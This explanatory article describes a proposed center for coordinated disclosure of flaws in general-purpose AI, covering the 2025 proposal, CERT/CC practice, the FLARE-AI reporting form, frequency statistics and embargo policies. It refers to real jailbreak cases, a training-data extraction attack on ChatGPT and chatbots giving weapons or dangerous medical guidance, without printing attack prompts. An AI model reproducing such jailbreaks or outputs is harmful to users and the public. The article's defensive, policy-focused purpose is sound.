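# A disclosure coordination center for flaws in general-purpose AI systems

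## What the center would do and why it was proposed

An AI disclosure coordination center is a proposed organization that would collect outside researchers' reports of flaws in AI systems and pass each report to every company and agency it concerns. The proposal covers general-purpose AI, meaning models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people use for all kinds of tasks. It comes from a March 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, whose 34 authors work in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. Two of the lead authors, Longpre and Appel, summarized the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* when the paper came out.

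Suppose a researcher finds a wording that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules (a "jailbreak"), and it also works on four other companies' chatbots. The researcher can write to the first company, but nobody has the job of telling the other four, or the many firms that have built products on those companies' models. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that a researcher may need to report such a flaw to a dozen organizations, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more.

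### What counts as a flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a reporting tool that grew out of the proposal, defines four words that outsiders tend to use interchangeably. The examples here are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behavior that let an AI system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects | An image generator whose maker promises output free of demographic bias draws almost every surgeon as a man |
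| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident, as security professionals use the word | An attacker can use a chatbot to run code on someone else's computer |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident, as safety engineers use the word | A chatbot tends to give bad advice to people in a mental health crisis |
| Incident | A real event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation | A user follows that advice and comes to harm |

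"Hazard" and "vulnerability" mean nearly the same thing here, and which one people use depends mostly on their profession. "Flaw" covers everything in the table, whether or not anyone meant harm and whether or not it has happened yet.

The word "flaw" matters because "vulnerability" would exclude some reports. In software, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, according to the definition that *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes from the main catalog of software vulnerabilities. The image generator's bias doesn't meet this definition, because nobody has stolen data, tampered with the system or knocked it offline. Many AI companies set similar limits on their "bug bounties", the programs that pay outsiders for finding problems. Longpre and Appel want those programs to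 accept safety and trustworthiness flaws too.

### How disclosure works in software

The idea of a coordinator comes from software security, where researchers and companies have spent about three decades developing a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD*, a finder discovers the weakness, a reporter notifies the vendor (whoever made or maintains the product), a deployer must install the fix, and a coordinator helps the others deal with one another. One person is often both finder and reporter, and a cloud company can be both vendor and deployer.

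CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, is a coordinator of this kind. According to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*, it has done the work since its founding in 1988. A case that goes through CERT/CC runs roughly like this:

1. A researcher sends in a report and asks for help. CERT/CC tries to verify it and decides whether to take the case. It turns away some valid reports because the problem is minor or staff time is short.
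2. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and plans an embargo, a period of private notice before publication. The usual length is 45 days from the first attempt at contact.
3. The vendor develops and tests a patch, with CERT/CC's help if necessary. CERT/CC also helps to warn downstream vendors, whose own products the weakness affects. If the original vendor never answers, CERT/CC tries to warn them anyway.
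4. A week or two before the publication date, CERT/CC shows a draft advisory to the vendor and the reporter.
5. On the agreed date CERT/CC, the vendor and the reporter may each publish an advisory, and deployers install the fix.

The embargo is a compromise between the vendor's need for time and the public's need to know. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, publication normally goes ahead on schedule whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC reasons that researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they have to go public themselves to make the vendor act. It also thinks a deadline shorter than 45 days would achieve little, because 45 days is already tough for a large organization. The reporter still owns the information and can publish it at any time. CERT/CC decides only how it handles the case and what appears on its own site.

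The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has a much narrower job. It keeps one record, with a unique identifier, for each publicly disclosed vulnerability so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue (CVE Program, *About CVE*). MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, manages the program, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees it. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that more than 530 organizations may issue the identifiers. Identifiers only name vulnerabilities, so a coordinator is still needed to get several vendors to prepare fixes and keep quiet until the same date.

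The two systems can also handle the same case differently. Cattell and colleagues describe a weakness that the security firm Skylight Cyber found in the antivirus maker Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT/CC published an advisory about it, but the weakness never received a CVE identifier.

### The proposal's three parts

The first part is a standard form, the AI Flaw Report. The researcher uses it to record which system they tested and when, what went wrong, how to reproduce the flaw, and which policies it violates. The form also includes tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first.

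The second part concerns what AI companies owe to third-party researchers, who test a system without being employed or contracted by its maker. These researchers run a legal risk because of companies' terms of service. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* cites terms that forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which can cover ordinary safety testing if read broadly. Its writers, Cohen and Sherrets, also co-wrote the proposal and work at HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs. The proposed remedy is a safe harbor. A company publishes rules of engagement, such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy, and commits to taking no legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke those rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) adds a technical safe harbor,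 which protects good-faith testers from account bans.

Longpre and Appel also think companies should pay for reports of flaws. They want each company to set up a channel where a researcher can file a report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes the problem. Many companies offer only an email address, which serves neither purpose.

The third part, the center, would receive the reports, sort them by urgency and route them to the affected parties. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the period before public disclosure and help handle requests for more time from companies still working on a fix.

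The list of recipients is longer than in a typical software case. Longpre and Appel name data providers, system developers, the hubs and hosting services that hold models, app developers, model distribution platforms and government agencies. The public would be told last, after a delay. Each recipient could respond differently to the same flaw. For instance, a data provider might withdraw a contaminated dataset, while an app developer who can't retrain someone else's model might add a filter in front of it.

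The center's proposers describe it in slightly different ways. Longpre and Appel mainly describe a switchboard that would pass reports along. Stanford HAI calls it a sort of public clearinghouse of known flaws and of developers' efforts to address them, and Cohen and Sherrets expect a hub that would also analyze the flaws it collects. A clearinghouse, unlike a switchboard, would have to keep a lasting record and publish it, and this record would provide the public accountability Stanford HAI mentions.

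The center also depends on the other two parts of the proposal. Researchers who fear a lawsuit may never send it anything, and without a common form its staff would have to rewrite every report for every recipient.

### Why the authors want a central body

Their main reason, as Appel explained to Stanford HAI, is that a flaw in one system can turn up in others with similar training data or a similar architecture. This also makes early publication riskier than it would be for a bug in a single product, because a method that one company has blocked may still work on its competitors' systems.

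The second reason for a center is the supply chain. Companies build general-purpose models into products, often without the public knowing, so an outsider can't list everyone who would benefit from a report. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) records an example that Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, gave at a 2024 workshop. A vulnerability in a model's API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model, affects the developer and every deployer using that API, and it isn't clear whom to tell. A new center wouldn't have a full list either, but it could build up contacts from case to case, whereas each researcher now starts from scratch.

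Longpre told Stanford HAI that people who find flaws today either email the developer discreetly and never hear back, or publicize the flaws on social media. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* adds that some researchers don't report flaws at all because they fear being banned or prosecuted. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

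More recent evidence mostly supports this account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) examines the bounty programs that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both programs require a non-disclosure agreement that leaves it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its models. Barton-Cooper also emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

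Some limited arrangements for sharing do exist. The same essay mentions an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is a channel between companies, and how much they use it is not public. Anthropic has also opened a program for cyberattack-related jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model that explicitly lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other vendors, but it covers only one kind of jailbreak at one developer.

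An older case shows how much disclosure has depended on researchers' own initiative. In 2023 a team that included Google researchers found an attack that made ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, reproduce pieces of its training data, including phone numbers and email addresses. The team told OpenAI on August 30, 404 Media reported, and OpenAI patched the problem. The researchers had allowed 90 days before publishing, which Cattell and colleagues call standard practice. The disclosure was orderly by the standards of software security, but the researchers had to set the deadline themselves and work out who else might need to know. They also believed that the patch dealt only with the method of attack, according to SecurityWeek. Some of the researchers later signed the 2025 proposal.

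### Where the idea came from

Zhu and colleagues trace the proposal to earlier work from 2024. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (Longpre, 2024) argued for legal protection. Cattell and colleagues then developed a framework that extended coordinated disclosure beyond security, and hundreds of testers later tried out the ideas at DEF CON, a hacker convention.

Cattell and colleagues argued that software's disclosure rules don't fit AI models without substantial changes, partly because models are expected to make mistakes. A spam filter will let some spam through, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only lead to extra training data. A report is valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter. Some other outputs, by contrast, are unacceptable even once. For most problems between these extremes, the reporter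 has to use a fair sample to show how often the bad output appears. This is presumably why Longpre and Appel recommend including frequency statistics in reports about a model's outputs.

Software also has version numbers, while a company that hosts its own model can change it with no visible sign to users. Once the company fixes a flaw, outsiders can no longer reproduce it. 404 Media had this problem when its reporters tried the ChatGPT attack and failed.

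The hardest difference is that whether a behavior is a flaw depends on what the developer meant the model to do, and developers differ. Cattell and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2, which came with an extensive model card (a document stating a model's intended uses and limits), with a model that the French company Mistral released with a sparse card, as a base for others to adapt. The same offensive answer could be a flaw in Llama 2 and expected behavior in Mistral's model. They therefore define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope stated in the model's card.

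That gives a company some room to avoid reports by documenting very little. The 2026 definition leaves less room because it also counts violations of "implicit" policies, but someone then has to decide what the implicit policy was. Cattell and colleagues would send disputes to an independent panel.

In their framework, a report goes to the vendor of the model in question, which accepts or rejects it, but there is no step for telling the vendor's competitors. The main thing the 2025 proposal added was a way to route reports across companies.

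The workshop where Carlini spoke came in between. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton held it online on October 28, 2024, with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Cohen and Sherrets say the proposal builds on its discussions. The speakers broadly agreed on the need for legal protection and more coordination, but disagreed about how new the problem was. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence, argued that AI evaluation is more complex than software testing because the systems are probabilistic and it is hard to determine how a harm comes about. Jonathan Spring of CISA wanted AI vulnerabilities handled within the existing system for software.

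Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at CERT, made a similar argument to Spring's. She said that about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems would disappear if developers followed secure development practices. Even by that estimate, the other half would remain. She was also counting only vulnerabilities, so her total probably excluded flaws such as a biased image generator.

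## Taking in a report and finding who is affected

A center would start work on a case when someone submits an AI Flaw Report. The table shows a completed report for an invented case in which a chatbot recommends too much painkiller. The main fields follow Longpre and Appel. A few details, such as the session numbers, come from the reporting tool FLARE-AI.

| Field | Invented entry | What the recipient uses it for |
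|---|---|---|
| System and version | Company A's chatbot, model 4.1, on the public website | Testing the same product in the same configuration |
| Time | March 3, 2:10 to 4:00 p.m. UTC, with session numbers | Finding the conversations in its logs and checking which version was running |
| Description | The chatbot recommends a dose above the safe maximum if the user says a pharmacist approved it | Choosing a team to handle the report |
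| Steps to reproduce | The exact prompt, entered in a new conversation each time | Confirming the flaw, and later checking the fix |
| Policy violated | Company A's rule against dangerous medical advice | Judging whether the behavior counts as a flaw |
| Triage tags | Physical harm, high severity, no known victims | Deciding how soon to act |
| Frequency | 12 bad answers in 200 runs | Estimating how many users could be at risk |

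The first field can be hard to fill in. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, with modes such as extended thinking, and people reach it through a website, an API or other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the means of access and, because local laws differ, the location. Most existing forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

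The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper describes an attack that recovered internal details of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but its field for the affected system lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo. Software that routes reports by that field would miss the mismatch, though a human reader would probably notice it. In this case the report would still reach the right company, because all three models are OpenAI's.

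### How often the flaw appears

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, which is why the report needs a frequency. Twelve bad answers in 200 runs is 6%, but another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different figure, so a careful reporter adds a range. A common choice is the Wilson interval. With n runs, an observed rate p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

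(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the painkiller prompt this gives about 3.5% to 10.2%.

Suppose the researcher then runs the same prompt 200 times on Company B's model and gets no bad answers. With p at zero, the upper limit reduces to z²/(n + z²), or about 1.9%, so the result doesn't rule out the flaw in Company B's model. A model that gave the bad answer in 1% of runs would still produce 200 clean runs in a row about 13% of the time. It would take about 3,800 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%. The test suggests that Company B's model is less prone to this flaw than Company A's, but a center would still have good reason to tell Company B.

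The interval accounts only for chance, not for the choice of prompt. Company B's model might handle this wording safely and fail on another. The 6% also applies to only one prompt, so it is a poor guide to medical questions in general. A researcher who tries fifty prompts and reports only the worst will make a chatbot look more dangerous than most users would find it.

For a jailbreak, though, the worst prompt may be the right one to report, because attackers look for it too. They can also try it repeatedly. If a jailbreak works 6% of the time and each attempt is independent, 50 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

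### Short forms and detailed forms

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025 for their FLARE-AI paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. AI developers, security organizations and databases of AI failures run most of the systems, and one is a framework from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body.

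The forms have little in common. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, and the form for MITRE's ATLAS, a project on attacks against AI systems, has 53. Three of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous reports, 8 have a process for coordinating with other bodies, and 9 have a route to publication. These counts describe what the forms and policies provide for, not how often anyone uses those processes.

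The experts disagreed about how long a form should be. Security researchers warned that a long form with many compulsory questions would discourage people from reporting. The companies and agencies that receive reports wanted more detail, because they need it to reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. They especially wanted to know whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms collect this.

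FLARE-AI requires reporters to fill in six fields and lets them fill in up to 30. The required fields are the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. The identifier doesn't have to be a name, because the team made contact details optional after hearing that requiring them would deter anonymous reporters.

Under this compromise, steps to reproduce, frequency figures and plans for publication are all optional, so a six-field report of the painkiller flaw could leave out the exact prompt and the count of 12 in 200. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will have to follow up with the reporter. They can't do that if the reporter left no contact details, unless the center runs an anonymous channel like the one Longpre and Appel want companies to provide.

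The consultation also changed some of the form's questions. The heading "Policy violations" became "Potential policy violations" because the original could read as a confession by the reporter. Academics pointed out that some flaws, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter users, do little harm to any one person but a lot across society, so the form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and society.

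Of the 49 experts, 14 were academics, the largest group. Nine came from AI developers and four from coordinating bodies. Most of the organizations were North American or European.

### How FLARE-AI sorts a report

A reporter starts by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers decide the type of report. The painkiller flaw would be reported as a hazard, because it has hurt nobody yet and involves no attacker. If a patient took the dose and fell ill, it would be reported as a real-world incident. A jailbreak is reported as a vulnerability, or as a security incident if somebody has used it to cause harm.

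The rest of the form depends on these answers. Questions about attackers appear only if misuse is plausible. When the reporter selects a product, links to the company's policies appear beside the question about violations.

At the end, FLARE-AI produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that other software can read. The file links each affected system to information about its developer. Conversion tools can adapt the file to the formats that CERT/CC and other recipients use. The reporter then sees a list of possible recipients, with the likely ones already selected. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, so the reporter can also download the file without sharing it with anyone.

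### Material that the center should not receive

If the reporter answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI doesn't accept the report. Such material can fall under strict liability laws, which don't allow good intentions as a defense. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting the evidence may itself be illegal, even when a model generated the images. Forwarding the images to ten companies could also create ten more illegal copies.

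FLARE-AI instead directs the reporter to specialized bodies. Experts in the consultation named the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. In the comparison of 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database is listed as offering guidance on such material, although Google's program sends researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

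The drawback is that the developer may not learn what its model can produce. To address this, child safety organizations suggested that the reporter send the evidence to a specialized body and a sanitized report through FLARE-AI. Some experts would have limited the sanitized report to fixed fields that identify the model and flag the risk. According to the paper, FLARE-AI blocks these reports entirely. A center could adopt the two-part approach, but it would need legal advice and staff who know how to respond when somebody attaches an image anyway.

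### Finding everyone affected

FLARE-AI suggests developers based on the systems that the reporter tags. In the invented case, the reporter tags Company A's chatbot, so Company A is on the list. Company B is missing because the reporter saw no bad answers from its system and so didn't tag it. The list also omits Company C, because nobody has tried the prompt on its model, and a pharmacy app whose users aren't told that it runs on Company A's model.

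Reporters can't be expected to close these gaps. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI team, says someone who spots a problem in one system isn't checking every other vendor for the same weakness. They also aren't checking the integrators, the firms that build other companies' models into their products.

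Somebody therefore has to test the other models or ask their developers to do it. Testing ten models 200 times each produces 2,000 answers, and a person or a reliable program has to judge every one. The tester also needs access to each model, and some companies' terms require permission. The center can more easily send the prompt to Companies B and C and ask them to run it, but each company it asks learns of a flaw that nobody has fixed. Company A is the best source for the pharmacy app because it knows who pays for its API, though it may not know about a product that one of its customers has built for somebody else.

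The center would also have to decide whom to ask first. Knowing the cause of the flaw would help, because it would suggest which other models are likely to share it. FLARE-AI has a section for causes, but academics in the consultation objected that an outsider often can't tell whether the training data, user feedback or the company's hidden instructions to the chatbot are responsible. This is especially true of closed models. The developer may work out the cause later, but the center would have to send its first requests before then, probably to every large developer of similar models.

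FLARE-AI can help when the reporter already knows that a flaw is widespread, or what the paper calls "universal" and Longpre and Appel call "transferable". It is designed to send reports of such flaws to CERT/CC so that CERT/CC can coordinate among several companies. But researchers who commented on the form were unsure whether to select each affected model or to note somewhere that the flaw was common across providers. The second option is quicker but leaves the software without the developers' names.

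A report of a flaw like the bad painkiller advice is also harder to route. The paper lists CERT/CC as the destination for security vulnerabilities and incident databases for harms that have already happened. It lists no coordinator for a hazard with neither an attacker nor a victim, though the 2025 proposal was meant to cover such flaws.

Longpre and colleagues leave supply-chain flaws to future work. They mention flaws that spread through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), dependence on another company's API, and shared training data. These are some of the main ways a flaw reaches companies the reporter has never heard of, so FLARE-AI doesn't yet solve the part of the problem that most needs a center.

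### Duplicate reports

If reporting becomes easier, more people will report the same flaw. This already happens in ordinary software. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how curl, an open-source project with billions of installations, receives duplicate reports when several people run the same AI tools on its code. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) recommends that disclosure programs use "aggressive duplicate clustering", which means grouping reports that seem to describe the same problem.

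Reports of AI flaws are harder to group than reports of software bugs. Two bug reports may lead to the same line of code, but an outsider has no code to check when deciding whether two differently worded jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that compares their meaning rather than just their exact text. The paper's list of major design changes doesn't include this suggestion. Because FLARE-AI stores no reports by default, it has nothing to compare a new one with, and each recipient can compare only the reports it has received. A center that kept a lasting record could match reports once for everybody.

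The center would have to be careful about closing a report as a duplicate. For example, OpenAI's 2023 patch for an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT may have blocked only that one method. A later report of another way to extract training data might look like a duplicate of a solved case, but it would be evidence that the flaw was still there.

Duplicate reports can also help the center find out who is affected. If one person reports the painkiller flaw in Company A's chatbot and another reports it in Company C's, the center learns without running a test that the flaw transfers. Several independent reports of the same flaw in one chatbot suggest that it is easy to find, which is a reason to deal with it sooner.

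### Companies with no clear channel

Once the center knows whom to tell, it needs somewhere to send the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 companies building products with substantial AI capabilities had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The share was 8% among companies that provide models and highest, at 68%, among data science and machine learning platforms. A center would therefore find the large developers fairly easy to reach and many of the other companies in the supply chain much harder.

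A channel may also exclude the flaw in question. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI issues in their policies at all. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies accepted or excluded particular problems:

| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model or its internal details) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions that a model then follows) | 10 | 4 |
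| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies seem most willing to accept reports about threats to their data and intellectual property, though the numbers are small and the policies change often. At least twenty companies updated theirs in 2024. The painkiller flaw is a harmful output, a category that slightly more policies exclude than accept.

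Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Some companies, including Google, have a separate channel for problems that their main program won't accept, so an excluded report may still be read if the outsider knows about that channel. FLARE-AI's website helps a little by listing 15 reporting systems and explaining when to use each one. For companies with no channel, a center would have to find a contact itself and keep the name for next time.

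### How much of FLARE-AI is running

Much of FLARE-AI's routing was still only a design when the tool came out on July 1, 2026. In the system the paper describes, a reporter can choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the software delivers the report through APIs and official email addresses. In their launch post, Zhu and colleagues called the tool a demo and said only a few organizations that had agreed to take part were receiving reports. Carnegie Mellon University names CERT/CC's case-handling platform as one of the connections. For most other recipients, the reporter gets a list of suggestions and a file that they must send to each recipient themselves.

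The team doesn't appear to have announced full routing since then or published any usage figures. The evidence that the form works comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They ran into confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination than existing systems.

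## Notifying developers and deciding when to publish

Once a center knows which companies a flaw affects, it has to decide when to tell each of them and when to tell the public. CERT/CC faced these decisions in 2025, after two people reported ways around the safeguards in several companies' chatbots. It published a public advisory on the case, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), on April 25.

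| Company | Date of notice | Days before publication | Statement on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | No |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | No |
| X | April 8 | 17 | No |

The usual 45 days would have ended on April 20 for the first five companies, so they got slightly more than the standard period, but X got much less. If CERT/CC had started a new 45-day period for X, publication would have been delayed until May 23.

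The advisory gives no reason for the later notice to Meta and X. CERT/CC may have learned late that the jailbreaks worked on their chatbots, or it may have had trouble finding a contact. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected products, but the advisory has no entry for Microsoft, so it doesn't show whether anybody told the company.

### Whom to tell first

CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* describes an approach in which a coordinator first notifies whoever has to create the fix, because companies further down the supply chain usually can't act until they have it. This works well when many products contain the same piece of software, because one company writes the patch and the others build it into their products.

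Coordination is harder when several companies have made the same mistake separately and each has to write its own fix. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes such cases as rare in ordinary software. One, a set of flaws from 2002 in a protocol for managing network equipment, is still among the most complex CERT/CC has coordinated. In another, CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 Android apps with the same error in their encrypted connections and dealt with thousands of vendors.

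A jailbreak that works on seven companies' chatbots is one of these hard cases because each developer has to retrain or filter its own model. If flaws often transfer between models, a center would regularly handle such cases, which CERT/CC sees only occasionally.

For the painkiller flaw, the center would first tell Companies A, B and C, which develop the models. It is less clear when to tell the maker of the pharmacy app that runs on Company A's model. The maker could add a filter that blocks dangerous doses, which would protect the app's users before Company A fixes its model, and that is a good reason to tell the maker early.

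The reason to wait is that every additional recipient might leak the report. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%, with seven recipients, and about 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, but CERT/CC finds that embargoes fail much more often as the number of parties grows. It suggests shorter embargoes for large cases, although these also tend to take longer to fix.

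A center could reduce the risk by giving the exact prompt only to model developers, and giving app makers a description of the flaw and a suggested filter. CERT/CC requires companies that join a case late to accept the existing embargo before they see the report.

### When one company is behind

Suppose Company A fixes its chatbot in a week and Company C needs three months. If everyone waits for Company C, Company A's users go three months without an explanation of what went wrong. If Company A publishes immediately, anyone can try the prompt on Company C's unfixed chatbot. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* describes the same dilemma for software and concludes that there is "no single right answer".

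In software, even releasing a fix can reveal the flaw, because attackers compare the patched code with the old code. Silvanovich (2026) wrote *Policy and Disclosure* for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. She thinks AI has made this comparison so fast that defenders should assume attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as the patch appears.

When a chatbot runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can change a filter without releasing a patch that others could study to find the flaw. Developers can therefore fix their systems as soon as each is ready, and they need a common date only for publication.

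CERT/CC discourages fast companies from publishing early by reminding them that there will be other cases. A vendor that repeatedly publishes early is likely to get no advance notice next time. CERT/CC also sometimes withholds a report from a vendor that it doesn't trust to cooperate. If the flaw is transferable, though, excluding a vendor would harm its users, because their chatbot would probably be the last one fixed.

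### Companies that don't answer

CERT/CC's advisory on the 2025 case has no statement from six of the seven companies and lists their status as "Unknown" for both jailbreaks. CERT/CC also writes in the advisory that various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, though the individual entries don't support this. Some companies may have replied privately, but a reader in April 2025 couldn't tell which chatbots still had the flaw.

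A center could avoid this by recording the dates when each company received the report, replied and changed its system, and the date when somebody retested the system. The record would still include a retest date for a company that preferred not to comment.

Vendors that don't reply are often just busy, and CERT/CC recommends giving them the benefit of the doubt and continuing to try to reach them. It also says that reporters and coordinators need not wait indefinitely for a vendor that makes no progress. Setting a publication date that doesn't depend on a reply solves most of the problem, because a company can't delay publication by staying silent.

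Some researchers may not want to contact a developer. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the nonprofit AI evaluator last updated in August 2026, allows it to give no advance notice to developers that offer researchers no safe harbor or have a pattern of retaliating against them. This protects the researcher but leaves the developer's users exposed. A center could protect both by passing on the report without naming its source.

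### What counts as fixed

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, warned in an early report that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partly, while being expensive or considerably reducing performance. It recommended that disclosures focus on limiting the damage and inform users as well as vendors.

Suppose Company A retrains its chatbot and the dangerous painkiller answer falls from 6% of runs to 0.5%. This is a big improvement for patients who ask in good faith, because one gets the dangerous answer for every twelve who did before. The same change would help much less against a jailbreak, because an attacker would need 200 attempts on average instead of 17, and a script can easily make that many unless the company notices and blocks the account. The center could reasonably call the painkiller flaw mostly fixed and a jailbreak with the same failure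 rate still open.

A flaw that is gone from one version of a model may return in the next, so Cattell and colleagues want the test data from each accepted report kept and rerun periodically. Transluce may hold back some of its attack prompts when it publishes, partly to check later whether the flaw is gone. A developer that had blocked only the published prompts would fail that check.

Since November 2026, Project Zero has published a bug's details 90 days after the report, whether or not the bug has been fixed, though it still tracks fixes. Silvanovich explains that the team often had to exchange several messages with a vendor before they agreed on whether a bug was fixed. The same policy would suit AI flaws well. A center could publish on the agreed date and give the latest measured failure rate for each model.

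### Whether to have an embargo, and for how long

The 2025 case illustrates the main argument for an embargo. If OpenAI had fixed its chatbot on March 16 and the reporters had published that day, the flaw would have been public two days before CERT/CC notified Meta and three weeks before it notified X.

The argument against an embargo is that users keep relying on a system without knowing what is wrong with it, while its developer feels little pressure to fix it quickly. An embargo also helps less if attackers find the flaw themselves. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers can use similar AI tools.

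Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's embargo from 90 days to 30 for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and to 45 for the rest. The change applies to reports Anthropic makes on or after January 1, 2027. Anthropic is making the change because, it says, different parties increasingly discover the same bug and models can now help write the fixes.

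The new periods cover bugs that Anthropic finds in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* leaves flaws that outsiders report in Claude to a separate policy. A version of the bounty terms that Anthropic has posted on HackerOne supports researchers' right to publish their reports about its systems but asks them to wait for the company's written confirmation. That gives Anthropic more control over the publication date than it will allow the companies it reports to.

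OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadline. When OpenAI finds a vulnerability in somebody else's software, it usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, though it may publish without consent if the vendor doesn't respond or attackers are already using the flaw.

| Whose policy | What it covers | Usual time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities that others report to it | 45 days |
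| Project Zero | Vulnerabilities it finds in software | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities it finds in others' software | 90 days, falling to 30 or 45 in January 2027 |
| OpenAI | Vulnerabilities it finds in others' software | No fixed period |
| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities it finds in publicly available AI systems | At most 60 days in general |
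| Transluce | Behavioral flaws it finds in AI systems | Decided case by case |

When Project Zero consulted vendors about shorter deadlines, they objected that an abrupt change would expose users to unfixed bugs. They also said that vendors might rush to fix bugs with deadlines and neglect more serious ones without them, and that vendors with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich says these objections are why the team is shortening its deadline in stages.

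Figures from Anthropic suggest that the worry about capacity is reasonable. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the others may have been reported too recently to expect a patch. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet published some serious vulnerabilities whose 90 days had passed, and gave those projects another 30 days.

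It is unclear whether AI flaws should have shorter or longer deadlines than software bugs. The developer of a hosted chatbot could manage with less time, because a fix reaches every user at once, whereas a software patch does nothing until people install it. But retraining a model and checking that it hasn't become worse at something else could take longer than correcting a line of code. The evidence that people quickly rediscover the same flaw comes from software bugs. Jailbreaks are probably rediscovered quickly too, since anybody with a chat window can look for them, but neither Anthropic nor Project Zero gives figures for this.

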